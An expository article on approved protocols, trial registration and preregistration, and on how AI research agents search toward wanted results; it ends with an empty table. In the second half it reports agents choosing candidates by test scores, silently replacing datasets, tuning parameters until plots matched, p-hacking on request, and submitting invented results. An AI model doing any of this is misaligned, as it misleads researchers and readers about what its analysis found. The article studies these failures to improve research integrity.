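# Approved protocols, recorded amendments and preregistration as prior commitments for experiments run by AI agents

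## What a prior commitment is, and the forms it takes in laboratories and journals

A prior commitment is a written plan, fixed before anyone knows the results, that states what an experiment will test, how it will run and how the researchers will judge the outcome. Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals for regulators must write one by law. Doctors who run clinical trials must enter them in a public register. Many psychologists, economists and political scientists now write such plans by choice. Prior commitments are also relevant to research agents, which are AI systems that design, run, analyse or write up experiments with little step-by-step human direction. Such an agent can now read earlier work, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code, look at the output, change the set-up, run it again and draft the paper without further instruction.

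### Why many tests produce false findings

A statistical test usually compares the data with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect being tested does not exist. By convention, researchers call a result significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the null were true. A test of a true null therefore gives a false positive one time in 20. If researchers run 20 independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

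The derivation takes three steps. Write α for the threshold and k for the number of tests. One test of a true null avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent these probabilities multiply, so all k tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − (1 − α)^k

If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k tests is 1 − (1 − α)^k. For α = 0.05, *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives this chance as 22.62% for five tests and 40.13% for ten. It passes one half at the fourteenth test and is about 64% at twenty, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) reports 99.41% for 100 tests.

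The tests in a real search are rarely independent. Twenty analyses of one dataset share most of their information, so their results are positively correlated, and at least one false positive is less likely than it would be with twenty independent tests. *Testing for clustering at many ranges inflates family-wise error rate (FWE)* makes this point for tests of spatial clustering, where tests at neighbouring distances mostly agree. If all twenty tests were identical, the chance of a false positive would fall to the 5% of a single test.

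Correlation between the tests offers little reassurance, because it doesn't change the expected number of false positives. Expectations add, so that number is always k × α, or 1 for twenty tests at α = 0.05. If fewer sets of tests contain a false positive, those that do must contain more of them on average. That average is about 1.6 for twenty independent tests and 20 for twenty identical tests.

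Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found this pattern in biological data. They simulated datasets with no real effects, or removed the effects from real datasets by shuffling the labels, and then applied a standard correction for multiple testing. With simulated data and real DNA methylation data, more than 95% of datasets gave no false findings, as the correction is meant to ensure. In the rest, false findings sometimes made up as much as 20% of everything measured. In metabolite data, with about 65 measurements per dataset, the share sometimes reached about 85%. Agreement among many analyses of one dataset is thus weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen variants that all point the same way may all reflect the same chance result.

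### Searching for a result

A specification is one complete set of choices of data, model, settings, measure and test that yields one result. Three rules for dropping outliers, four sets of control variables, two outcome measures and two tests make 48 specifications. Specification search means trying many specifications and choosing which one to report based on the results. People call it p-hacking when the aim is statistical significance. A researcher can do it without being dishonest, for example by trying a second outlier rule because the first gave "noisy" results and stopping when the results look clean.

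In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that ordinary freedom in collecting, analysing and reporting data pushed psychology's actual false-positive rate far above its nominal maximum of 5%. In their 2018 retrospective, *False-Positive Citations*, they wrote that the integrity of experimental psychology depends on fully disclosing methods, sharing materials and data, and, above all, preregistering analyses.

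A related habit is hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. The researcher finds a pattern, builds a hypothesis to fit it, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. The data then seem to test the hypothesis, but they could hardly have failed to support it because it was derived from them.

Both habits make it hard to tell confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for claims worth testing. Exploration is a good way to do science, and most discoveries start there. But a reader who mistakes an exploratory result for a confirmatory one will read "5%" where the true figure might be 40% or 64%. A plan written beforehand lets the reader tell the two apart, because it fixes k, or at least the specification that counts, before the data can influence the choice.

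### Good laboratory practice

Good laboratory practice (GLP), the oldest of the four main forms of commitment, grew out of a fraud case, and statistics had little to do with its origin. GLP is the set of legal rules for planning, running, recording and reporting the non-clinical safety studies that companies submit to regulators. These studies are mostly tests of drugs, pesticides, additives and other chemicals on animals and cells.

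In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all the tests that private American laboratories ran (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023, *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*). Staff replaced dead rats with live ones and kept no record of it. An assistant toxicologist testified that Paul Wright, who directed the rat laboratory, filled gaps in the body-weight data with numbers "out of his head".

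Monsanto, the customer, had a part in this too. When one study of PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, came out less favourably than the company had hoped, it arranged for IBT to repeat some of the work and "arrive at better conclusions". This was a plain case of searching for a wanted result, done by repeating animal tests rather than statistical analyses. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to the words "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report, and IBT changed them to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". A federal grand jury indicted four men in 1981 over tests of a different chemical, an antibacterial for soaps, and a court convicted three of them, including Wright, in 1983. Rosner and Markowitz have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto over PCBs, so their reading of the company's motives should be treated with some care, but the convictions don't depend on it.

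The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first proposed GLP rules on 19 November 1976, after inspections of toxicology laboratories found problems, according to FDA (1984). It issued the final rule on 22 December 1978, and the rule took effect in June 1979. The FDA's brief account mentions poor practice at several laboratories but does not name IBT. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, more bluntly traces GLP to fraudulent safety studies submitted to the FDA. The OECD then made the rules international through its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), which requires a member country to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of GLP. The decision explicitly aimed to avoid duplicate tests and trade barriers.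 The OECD revised the Principles in 1997.

Under FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), every study needs an approved written protocol (the OECD calls it a "study plan") that sets out the study's objectives and methods. The sponsor is the person or company that initiates and pays for the study, or submits it to the regulator. The study director is the one person responsible for the conduct of the whole study, and signs both the protocol and the final report. The study begins on the day the study director signs the protocol. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) states that from then on, the protocol can change only through a formal procedure. It also explains that the agency insisted on a "single, fixed point of responsibility" in the study director because its inspectors had seen that without one, staff could receive conflicting instructions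 and carry out the protocol badly.

A signature on the protocol would not have stopped someone from inventing body weights, and GLP guards against fraud mainly through the records around the protocol. The laboratory must keep its raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work, looks for unauthorised departures from the protocol and compares the final report with the raw data. The unit also keeps a master schedule of every GLP study at the laboratory, indexed by test substance, so a quiet second attempt at a disappointing study would appear on it.

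GLP does not include a scientific judgement of the plan by an outsider. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), a set of answers to questions from industry, states that the agency "does not per se validate protocols". Laboratories may submit a new protocol for comment but don't have to. The regulations concern process, and scientists assess the merit of a study separately. In the OECD version, quality assurance staff verify that the plan contains the required information, but a badly designed study can still meet all of these requirements.

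The sponsor approves the protocol. The agency requires this because early inspections had found laboratories changing protocols without telling the sponsor, in ways that harmed the validity of the studies. Sponsor approval therefore guards against misconduct by the laboratory, but it does little to protect the public from a sponsor who wants a favorable result, which was the problem with the PCB studies according to Rosner and Markowitz. The protocol also usually stays private. Government inspectors can read it, but they must by law keep trade secrets confidential.

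Early screening and range-finding studies are exploratory, and they fall outside GLP if the laboratory labels them properly and the range-finding only helps to choose doses for a later study. The company must still submit range-finding results with its application, so it can't use the exemption to hide them.

Penalties range from rejection of a study to withdrawal of a product's approval, prosecution, and disqualification of the whole laboratory. In the 1979 answers, FDA added that it may accept a non-compliant study if the sponsor can show that the lapses did not compromise the study's validity. But a technically bad study can never establish that a product is safe, though it may still reveal a hazard, so a company that breaks the rules can lose the use of its favorable results while the unfavorable ones still count.

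### Clinical trial registration

GLP covers tests on animals and cells. For trials on people, the main worry was instead that companies and researchers ran trials and published nothing when they disliked the results. Registration means entering a trial in a public database before the first patient joins, so that outsiders know it exists and can ask what happened to it.

A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, now the largest registry of clinical trials, but the law covered only serious and life-threatening diseases and provided no funding or enforcement. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for failing to reveal trial results that suggested some antidepressants might be harmful. Soon afterwards the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials, a policy that took effect in July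 2005. Congress added penalties in 2007. The journals' threat probably did more than the statute, since investigators wanted to be able to publish in leading journals. However, a registry entry need not include a full analysis plan, so registration guards against unreported trials better than it guards against researchers trying many analyses and reporting the most favourable.

### Preregistration and registered reports

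Preregistration applies the same idea in fields without a regulator. Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan, usually in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, before they collect or see the data. The practice spread in psychology in response to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published studies did not produce the same findings when others repeated them. Economists and political scientists often add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the statistical analysis in detail. Neither document needs approval, and how well they work among human researchers is disputed.

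A registered report adds peer review of the plan, which GLP and simple preregistration lack. The researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they have results. Peer reviewers can demand changes while the plan is still easy to change. If the journal is satisfied, it commits in principle to publish whatever the study finds. After the study, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions. The journal's commitment removes much of the motive to search for a positive result, because a null result no longer prevents publication.

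The idea of Registered Reports goes back at least to 1975, when Martin Johnson proposed it in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. The psychologist Chris Chambers introduced the modern format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. *Nature* adopted it in 2023 for a few behavioural fields, and on 3 June 2026 its publisher, Springer Nature, announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) that the journal would open the format to every subject it covers. *Nature* had mostly confined the format to confirmatory research, but eligible work now includes large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods.

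### The four forms compared

The GLP entries below follow the wording in FDA's *Protocol and Conduct*, which presents the FDA, US Environmental Protection Agency and OECD texts side by side.

| | GLP protocol | Trial registration | Preregistration, with or without a pre-analysis plan | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the plan** | Study director and sponsor; under the OECD text, the sponsor only where national law requires it | Nobody at the registry judges its merit; an ethics committee reviews the trial separately | Nobody | Peer reviewers and a journal editor |
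| **Is it public?** | Usually not; inspectors can read it | Yes | Usually, sometimes after a delay | Usually, at the latest with the finished article |
| **What fixes the date** | The study director's dated signature | The registry's time stamp | The registry's time stamp | The journal's acceptance in principle |
| **How changes go on record** | A signed, dated amendment with reasons, kept with the protocol | Dated updates to the entry | A dated update, or a statement in the article | Disclosure in the article; large changes may go back to the editor |
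| **What happens on breach** | Rejected study, disqualified laboratory, prosecution | Refusal by journals; legal penalties in some countries | No formal penalty; readers may trust the result less | The journal can withdraw its acceptance |

The forms differ in every row of the table. For example, the form with the strongest penalties involves the least outside scrutiny of the science, while the worst penalty under the most closely scrutinized form is a lost publication. Telling an AI system to "preregister it" is therefore quite different from telling it to "get the protocol approved."

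A research agent also fits awkwardly into these roles. It does the work of the laboratory staff and much of the study director's, while the person who launched it has roughly the sponsor's role, often with the same interest in a good result. The FDA rule defines the study director as an individual, a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training and experience, so under GLP a human would still have to sign. All four forms also developed for experiments that took far more time and money than writing the plan. It was impractical to run a two-year rat study in secret just to learn what the protocol should predict, but an agent can run a ten-minute computing experiment forty times before it starts writing the plan.

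## How AI research agents search toward a wanted result

A research agent can end up with the result someone wanted in three ways. The developer may have built software that scores every attempt and keeps the best-looking one. The user may word the request so that the agent looks for a particular answer. Or the agent may work honestly every time, while a person runs it repeatedly and keeps the report they like best. A plan written beforehand can help in each case, but it would have to contain quite different things.

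### Selection inside the search loop

Many research agents generate several versions of an experiment, run them, score each one, and then develop or report the version with the highest score. Whether this is sound depends on what goes into the score. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions of it, and keep a third set, the test data, for one final measurement. If the test results help to choose the version, the final measurement will tend to be too high.

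A rough calculation shows how much reporting only the best score overstates accuracy. Suppose several versions are equally accurate, and each test score equals the true accuracy plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of five scores then exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.16σ, and the highest of twenty by about 1.87σ. If the true accuracy is 80% and there are n test examples, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 4 percentage points for 100 examples and 0.4 points for 10,000. Reporting the best of twenty scores therefore adds about 7.5 points on the small test set and less than one point on the large one. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because versions tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes.

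Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems for this fault, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can take a project from a research question to a finished paper without human help. The researchers invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". For example, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to build a model that predicts the label.

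In both systems the scoring step can see the test results. To find out whether they influence the choice, Luo and colleagues had each system carry out full research projects and log every trial. From each of 20 projects they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second copy of each set and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation result now had the worst test result. Each system's own scoring step picked a winner ten times from every set, which gave 200 choices per condition:

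| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

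When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the best candidate more often than any other. Neither system's choices would have changed if the scoring step had relied on training and validation results alone.

The reversed scores are artificial. Candidates that do well in validation usually do well in the test too, and a careful scientist who saw the two disagree this badly would look for a bug. So 49% is not an estimate of how often the system reports bad work. But the system clearly uses test results to choose among candidates, which inflates the published scores even if nobody involved wants a false result. Both systems also ran on language models that are now well out of date, though a newer model would not necessarily fix the problem,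 which comes from the choice of numbers the software passes to the scoring step.

Luo and colleagues also checked for a cruder form of misconduct, training on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a system that had not trained on those labels was unlikely to score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. Some scores were still above these limits, including three of 100%, because the software had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample of it or with data it had generated itself. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five of its 20 runs and Agent Laboratory in two of its runs, and several of the finished papers did not mention it.

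They found no deliberate misuse of metrics either. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one weighted by shape and one by colour, and then added label errors that lowered one of them. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 often reported some other measure that it had not been asked to use. These choices were arbitrary and could make a result look worse as easily as better.

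When asked to pick four of 20 benchmark datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly over easy and hard datasets, but when researchers showed it the best previous score on each, the share of easy datasets rose from 18% to 47%. This resembles a researcher choosing a test that is easy to do well on, although a system that treated high previous scores as a sign of quality would behave the same way.

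An agent that can see what a wanted result should look like can also drift toward it without any explicit scoring step. The reading notes *llm research* describe a 2026 case in which the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a paper in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. After three days he had a professional-looking draft. He then discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched, when it should have been looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

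### A push from the user's wording

Users can ask agents directly to search for a significant result, and whether the agents comply depends heavily on how the request is worded. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying specification search, summarises an experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026). They ran 640 analysis sessions with two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request to produce significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, with instructions to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant one. The agents wrote nested loops over the available settings and ranked the output by significance.

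Refusing the second request may not be the right response. The package's developers argue that an agent should compute the upper bound, label it as the maximum of a search, report the whole search, and state that its p-value no longer has the usual meaning. On this view, the agents' mistake was to present a result selected by a search as an ordinary finding.

The developers also measured what such a loop can achieve. They generated a dataset in which the treatment has no effect and listed 25,920 defensible specifications for analysing it. Running them all took about twelve seconds, and 1,268 (4.9%) were significant at the 5% level, about what chance predicts. But a program that tried specifications in random order, stopping at the first significant one or after 60 attempts, found a significant result in 68% of datasets with no effect. Sixty independent tests would have found one in 95%, so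 the overlap between specifications lowers the risk of a false positive, but most of it remains. A "greedy" search, which starts from a sensible specification and improves one choice at a time, found a significant result in 64% and tried about 25 specifications.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, pushed models much more gently. They generated price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They designed the data so that the merger eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the other three, for an average increase of 4.17%. Fourteen models from four companies analysed the same data under three wordings of the request, in which the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. Most models ran 30 times under each wording.

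The strongest models' estimates generally moved toward the stated wish. The request to show no effect sharply cut the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate models under the neutral wording. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may cause both results, because an analyst who knows more methods is better able to find one that gives the answer the user seems to want. They also considered the opposite theory, that a more capable model would ignore the user's wish as irrelevant, but these models did not. The sample was small, with only fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

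In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that wording changed the agents' verdicts much more than it changed their analyses. They reused a project in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, all using the same survey data. Few of the teams had concluded that it does. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each under every wording. Telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed the hypothesis made little difference. Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from two to five and Codex's from three to four, increases that could be due to chance.

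They then told the agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex in five, up from three. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the margins of error overlapped. With 20 runs per condition, the study could have missed a moderate shift in the estimates, but the change in Claude Code's verdicts is far too large to be chance.

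This seems to conflict with Allen and Peterson, who found that the estimates themselves moved. The two teams probably differ because they counted different things. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate that an agent produced, often more than 50 in a run, while Allen and Peterson recorded the one overall figure that each response put forward. If an agent ran the same set of analyses but chose a different estimate as its main result, only Allen and Peterson's measure would change. Someone who checks only the spread of an agent's regressions could miss this.

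*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, with 4,946 runs by four models on three datasets. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more national television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity each analysis had to estimate. They varied the wording of the prompt from sceptical, through neutral and enthusiastic, to openly encouraging the model to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and excluded those with serious faults, which left 3,303.

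Even among the runs that passed, the most confirmation-seeking wording produced more support for the hypothesis than the sceptical wording, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming question. The agents found this support through ordinary choices. Those under pressure removed outliers more often in the programming data, tended to ignore the survey weights in the television data, and used less cautious standard errors in the football data. A reviewer who saw only one of these choices would probably accept it.

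The auditor caught some of the search. It excluded 53% to 57% of runs under the two confirmation-seeking wordings, against 21% to 23% under the other three. These exclusions narrowed the gap in p-values between wordings. So auditing removes the more aggressive searches but leaves those that look defensible.

### One report out of many honest runs

Agents also disagree with each other when nobody pushes them toward a particular result, as human analysts do. When 29 human teams analysed the football data in an earlier study, 20 found significant bias and nine did not. Coordinating those teams took months, but one person can start 29 agents in an afternoon and report only one agent's result.

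The previous section's formula for repeated tests applies here with a small change. If q is the share of honest runs that would support a hypothesis, given the data, then a person who runs the agent m times has a 1 − (1 − q)^m chance of getting at least one supporting report. The probabilities can be multiplied even though every run uses the same data, because each run starts with no memory of the others. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, two of 20 Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis, which gives a rough estimate of 10% for q. At that rate, seven runs give a 52% chance of at least one supporting report, and 22 runs give a 90% chance.

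The chosen paper would also look thorough, with many robustness checks, because Claude Code ran an average of 53 specifications under the neutral wording, about three times as many as the human teams. Every step in the paper could be honest, but the paper would contain no trace of the selection, which happened outside the agent.

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) discusses 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance for the Social Catalyst Lab's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project. Each paper uses real data to estimate the effect of a policy. If none of the policies had any effect, and each paper reported a single honest test at the 5% level, about 33 of the 651 would still report a significant effect. This does no harm as long as readers can see all 651 papers, but if someone circulated only the 33, they would look like a large and consistent body of evidence for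 effects that don't exist.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines a related case, in which the AI model is the subject of the experiment. An irrelevant number can pull people's estimates toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring in language models under 2,430 specifications, varying the model family, the system prompt, how far the irrelevant number lay from a sensible answer, how the model received it, the content of the questions, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to none to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and report "consistent evidence" across model families, even though most other combinations would have given a different result.

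Not all of that spread is arbitrary. Models may differ in how they anchor, and a distant number may have a different effect from a near one, so some of the 2,430 specifications address different questions. Others reflect different ways to answer the same question, such as how to treat outliers. The total range therefore exaggerates how far a dishonest researcher could shift the result on a single well-defined question, though it is a fair estimate for a claim as loose as "language models show anchoring".

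Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI models are unusually exposed to this kind of search because they are both cheap and flexible. Each run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can change almost anything. Experiments on people are slower and more expensive, and standard machine-learning benchmarks fix the test set and the measure of success. The economist John Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in 2023, seeing little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Their point has some force, since a sceptic can rerun such a cheap experiment. But a rerun only confirms that the published version works, and the sceptic still has to guess which alternatives the researcher tried.

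The ease of running many analyses also helps honest researchers. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that it is now trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable variant of an analysis and reports them all. A user can ask Claude Code to replicate the paper and then add variations. Whether this work exposes or hides a search for a wanted result depends on whether the researcher reports every variant.

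### What a prior plan could have caught

Undisclosed changes of dataset or measure are the easiest to check against a plan. If the plan names the dataset, its size and the measure of success, a run that uses a smaller sample or a different measure has departed from it. Someone still has to notice the change, and the paper alone may not be enough. Luo and colleagues found this when they tested an automated auditor with and without the logs and code.

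Selection on test results is harder to prevent, because the software can keep doing it even when the plan forbids it. A plan for The AI Scientist v2 could state that validation accuracy alone will decide which candidate goes into the paper, but the program would violate that plan as long as its scoring step receives the test scores. The developer, or whoever holds the data, would have to withhold the test scores from the agent until it has chosen a candidate.

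The rule that turns estimates into a verdict is the part of a plan most useful against pressure from the user. Alizadeh and colleagues found that 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had an explicit rule when the prompt was worded neutrally, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. When the prompt told the agent to find supporting results, only eight plans had a rule, and at least ten of the 12 runs without one supported the hypothesis. They conclude that the agent reached the wanted verdict more by leaving the rule out than by loosening it.

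The paper's figures suggest that having a rule did not help much either. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of the 20 runs under that instruction, so even if all 12 runs without a rule did so, at least six of the eight with a rule did too. Part of the reason is that the agent wrote its own rule after reading the instruction. Strict rules that count significant coefficients appeared in two plans, down from six. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted the plan's rule, down from ten. In one run, the test that Claude Code's main specification called for was non-significant, and the agent based its verdict on a looser count instead. A rule probably needs to be written by someone who does not share the user's wish and applied by someone other than the agent.

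A long plan does not necessarily constrain an agent's analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier version of the same paper, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found that plans had a median length of 1,090 words for Claude Code, 702 for Codex and 151 for the human teams. None of Codex's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 specifications on average, but it ran 53 and exceeded its own plan in every run. Extra checks give the agent more results to choose from when it writes the conclusion, though they are not a fault in themselves.

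A plan written inside a single run cannot prevent selection between runs. Twenty agents can each write a good plan and follow it, and the user can still publish only the report with the result they wanted. The commitment would have to cover the whole batch by stating how many runs there will be and how their results will be combined into one answer. A master schedule of runs, like the schedule of studies that GLP laboratories keep, would serve the same purpose.

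A plan also loses much of its value if the agent already knows the answer. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues often saw analysts state the main finding of the football study before looking at the data, because the result is famous and was presumably in the models' training text. An agent working on old public data may therefore know the results before it writes its plan, and the plan's time stamp would not reveal that.

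A plan cannot prevent some other failures. Some of Bertran and colleagues' agents could not open the data files because of a faulty set-up, but they still submitted confident reports with invented results. The invented body weights at IBT were another such failure. People can also ask models to fabricate research. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reported a test of 13 models in which users could get every one to help with academic fraud or junk science. Versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, and Grok and early GPT models did worst.

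A plan also doesn't prevent plain mistakes. Bertran and colleagues excluded some runs of the two Qwen models, and 42% of those runs had misidentified a variable. An agent can make that error while following its plan exactly. The plan may also commit the agent to a poor method. In Allen and Peterson's hospital data, a standard, correctly specified regression gives an average effect of 1.8%, because it pools the months before the price rises had built up with the months after. Even an agent that preregistered that regression and reported it faithfully would have put the eventual price rise at less than half its true size.

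## Deciding whether to commit in advance: results and costs among human researchers

A plan takes time to write and rules out some analyses, so the case for requiring one depends partly on whether plans have improved research done by people. The main studies compare researchers who committed in advance with those who did not. None assigned the commitment at random, so other differences between the groups could explain much of what the studies found.

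### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, had supported the trials since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works. Only two of the 25 published later (8%) did. Investigators had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier 30.

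Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Unpublished null results are unlikely to be the cause, because nearly all trials of this size are published. The later trials used a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so they were not made harder by comparing new drugs with effective old ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

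Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. This is the best evidence that registration mattered, because if the investigators had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the old rate of 57%.

Even so, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000, because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Many of the entries also probably date from after the trial had begun, since 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. An entry made at that stage could still fix the primary outcome before anyone saw the results, but it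 is a weaker commitment than one made before the trial began.

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites two other studies of medical registration, which had mixed results. Fang and Humphreys compared p-values from before and after medical journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced drug trials' bias toward the sponsor's product.

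### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration in psychology

In 2021 Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, picked at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

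A short calculation shows why 96% is hard to believe. Let p be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w the power of the studies (the chance that a study detects an effect that exists), and α the significance threshold. If researchers ran one test per hypothesis and published every result, the share of positive results would be

pw + (1 − p)α

The share of positive results can't exceed the studies' statistical power as long as power is larger than α. A 96% rate would therefore require at least 96% power, and almost every hypothesis would have to be true. Many psychology studies have far less power than that. If the studies had 80% power and about half of the hypotheses were true, one would expect a rate of 44%.

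But the 52-point gap reflects more than the effect of a plan. A registered report also brings peer review and a promise of publication, which Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe as a remedy for several kinds of reporting and publication bias. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that Scheel's team counted partial support as support, which may have raised the figure for ordinary papers.

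Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that parapsychology had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that these reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. If psychic powers don't exist, every positive result in the field is an error, so the difference can't mean that the format suppressed true discoveries.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues took 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize, leaving out registered reports. They matched each one with a non-preregistered study from the same year that had an overlapping reference list. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The average effect size was smaller in the preregistered group, at 0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale, but the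 difference could be due to chance. The preregistered studies had much larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116. They also used a power analysis to choose the sample size more often, in 55% of studies against 23%.

People cite this group's work both for and against preregistration. Vaccaro lists it among early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, while the psychologist Luke Conway has used the comparison of 193 pairs to ask whether science should drop preregistration. The comparison is weak evidence for either view. It found no reduction in positive results, but a fairly large reduction could have gone undetected, because the confidence interval for the share of positive results among preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%.

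The team also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they counted the first result for each hypothesis in the plan. For the others, they counted nearly everything in the results section because they expected the main hypotheses to be hard to identify. Minor tests are probably positive less often than the test a paper was written to report, so this method may have lowered the rate of positive results for ordinary studies and hidden a real difference. Self-selection could have the opposite effect, since careful researchers may be more likely both to preregister and to avoid false positives even without it.

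Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in others. However, they did not match the papers by topic, and their preregistered group included some registered reports.

| Comparison | Positive results with prior commitment | Positive results without | Result counted |
|---|---|---|---|
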